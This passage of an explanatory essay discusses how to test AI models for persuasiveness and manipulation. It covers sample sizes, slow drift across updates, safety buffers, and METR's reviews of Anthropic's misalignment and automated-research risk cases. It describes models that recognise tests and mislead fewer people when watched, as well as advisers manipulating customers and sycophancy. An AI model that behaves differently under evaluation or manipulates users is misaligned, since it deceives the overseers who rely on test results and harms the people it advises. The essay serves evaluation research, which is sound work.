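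If the developer asks for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the sample for a fourfold step from 6,850 to about 2,500 people per model. But the slope is uncertain, and at the low end of its interval (1.07 points), the unadjusted test would need about 15,000 people per model.

At an assumed £3 per participant, the unadjusted test of a fourfold step would cost about £41,000 and the test of a twofold step about £164,000. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so expense is a weak reason for large developers not to run the tests. They may be too expensive for a small firm adapting someone else's model, or for a regulator that wants to test every release on several subjects.

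### Small tests and slow drift

Large jumps can be detected with far fewer people. A difference of 3.5 points, as between the two versions of GPT-4o, needs only about 510 people per model. A developer could afford to run a test of that size after every update, and it would probably catch the kind of sudden change that there is some theoretical reason to fear.

This test would be very poor at catching gradual change. With 510 people per model, it would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the 0.96-point increase from a fourfold step. Suppose the savings developer takes four such steps and compares each adviser with the one before. There is a 60% chance that all four tests find no significant difference, although the last adviser is 3.8 points more persuasive than the first. In that case, the developer could honestly report after each step that it had found no significant increase in persuasiveness.

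A simple remedy is for the developer to keep the first adviser available and compare every new one with it. After four steps, the same small test would have an 87% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should also write down in advance the largest total increase it will accept. Otherwise it could keep dismissing the latest increase as too small to matter.

Propensity is easier to track because the developer can use simulated customers. Detecting a rise in misleading replies from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 conversations with each model, which a computer can run overnight. But the AI judge may not recognise a misleading reply, and real customers may not prompt the same behaviour.

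### Getting more from each test

A developer can also improve what it tests. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that, when it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N sampling (generating several replies and keeping the best). Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. That may be right for the abilities it was testing, but the omission could matter a lot for persuasion, given how much choosing among replies helped a small Llama model.

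A test would therefore be less likely to underestimate small models if they were fine-tuned to persuade and could choose among many replies. But such a test doesn't show how often an ordinary version would manipulate. The savings developer could use a small adviser fine-tuned for sales to estimate the most harm a salesperson could do with it, and would still need to test the ordinary adviser separately.

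No single task is enough either, because model rankings on different manipulation tasks barely correlate. The savings developer could vary how bad the account is for the customer, how strongly the instructions push for a sale and whether they forbid misleading claims. Otherwise, the developer might declare an adviser safe after testing it only with customers whom the account suited.

Testing more conditions also produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the developer runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will suggest a problem. The usual correction makes each comparison stricter, so the developer needs nearly twice as many people to keep the same statistical power. Even with the correction, the tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

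For long manipulations such as the ten-step sale, testers can measure the component skills, which may improve while the overall success rate is still close to zero. But a good adviser needs many of the same skills. A model that notices anxiety can reassure a customer or exploit her, so rising scores on component skills may only reflect general improvement. To limit such false alarms, the developer could also measure how the model uses these skills when it has something to gain. Testers also can't use this method to anticipate a manipulation whose steps nobody has worked out.

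Repeating the tests after every post-training change addresses the failure behind GPT-4o's sycophancy more directly than testing only when compute increases or every six months. A rule based only on compute would not have required a new test for that update, and a six-month interval would have let several updates accumulate between tests. But the tests also have to measure sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests of that update didn't.

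New tools, such as email, can also give a model opportunities to manipulate people even if it hasn't been retrained. The savings developer could sensibly run the small test after any change to the model's training, instructions or tools, and the large one once or twice a year.

### Checking whether the safety margin is real

Incremental testing always relies on a forecast, stated or not, that nothing dangerous will appear between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy made this forecast explicit by calling for tests with a sixfold buffer, which were supposed to give a warning while models were still well short of the dangerous level.

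In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that one set of its tests hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It relied on experience and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It then replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models.

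For persuasion, a buffer defined by compute would give a false sense of security, because a sixfold increase in compute adds only about 1.2 points on the curve, about a third of the difference between the two GPT-4o releases. The savings developer would do better to define the buffer in points of persuasion or in the rate of misleading replies, and to make it wide enough to cover the largest jump from any past update.

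The developer could also record a forecast before each test and score it afterwards, as Wu and Wei did for safety probes. This would show whether the margin had been wide enough in the past and make it harder to explain away a surprise. The main limitation is that the record builds up slowly. Suppose a method's ranges should contain the true value 80% of the time, and the developer accepts the method only if at least seven of eight forecasts succeed. A method that was right half the time would pass about 4% of the time, but one that was right 80% of the time would pass only half the time. At one forecast per Anthropic Risk Report, eight forecasts would take two to four years, and by then the models might have changed too much for the record to be useful.

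The developer could collect evidence faster by forecasting many behaviours at once, or by predicting test results for checkpoints within a training run. Those forecasts wouldn't be independent, though, because one change in training could make them all wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these improvements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users. Stronger models may be better at recognising tests, which would distort comparisons with weaker ones. Suppose an AI adviser misleads 10% of customers it believes are real but only 2% of those it believes are part of a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.4%. If its successor misleads both groups at the same rates but recognises 70% of tests, the measured rate falls to 4.4%, and the developer would report that manipulation had almost halved.

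Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case for its models' safety, partly because models are getting better at detecting and manipulating tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It found misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Making tests more like real use and studying records of real use should both reduce the problem, but neither lets the developer be sure that it has gone.

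### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

Few outsiders have been able to judge how much a developer's tests establish. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The argument rested partly on experience with earlier, weaker models, which suggested that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the newer, stronger ones. Anthropic listed as a limitation that relevant abilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

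That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

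The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. The review concerns sabotage and loss of control, so it doesn't show how good anyone's manipulation tests are, but its reasoning also applies to manipulation. If a model is safe because it can't yet do something, that provides little reassurance about a successor that can. If an AI adviser doesn't manipulate customers because it lacks the skill, its developer should expect to start almost from scratch with the next one. Evidence that the adviser avoids manipulation even when it would succeed would be more reassuring.

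Agreeing on whether a model has reached a threshold can be just as hard. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after getting much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

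Anthropic revised the definition of its automated-research threshold in both April and July, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. A threshold for manipulation would probably be even harder to define, because it depends on how people respond as well as on what the model can do. The savings developer can avoid some of this trouble by setting measurable limits before testing, such as a maximum share of customers who open an account that is wrong for them, and by letting someone outside the company see the raw results.
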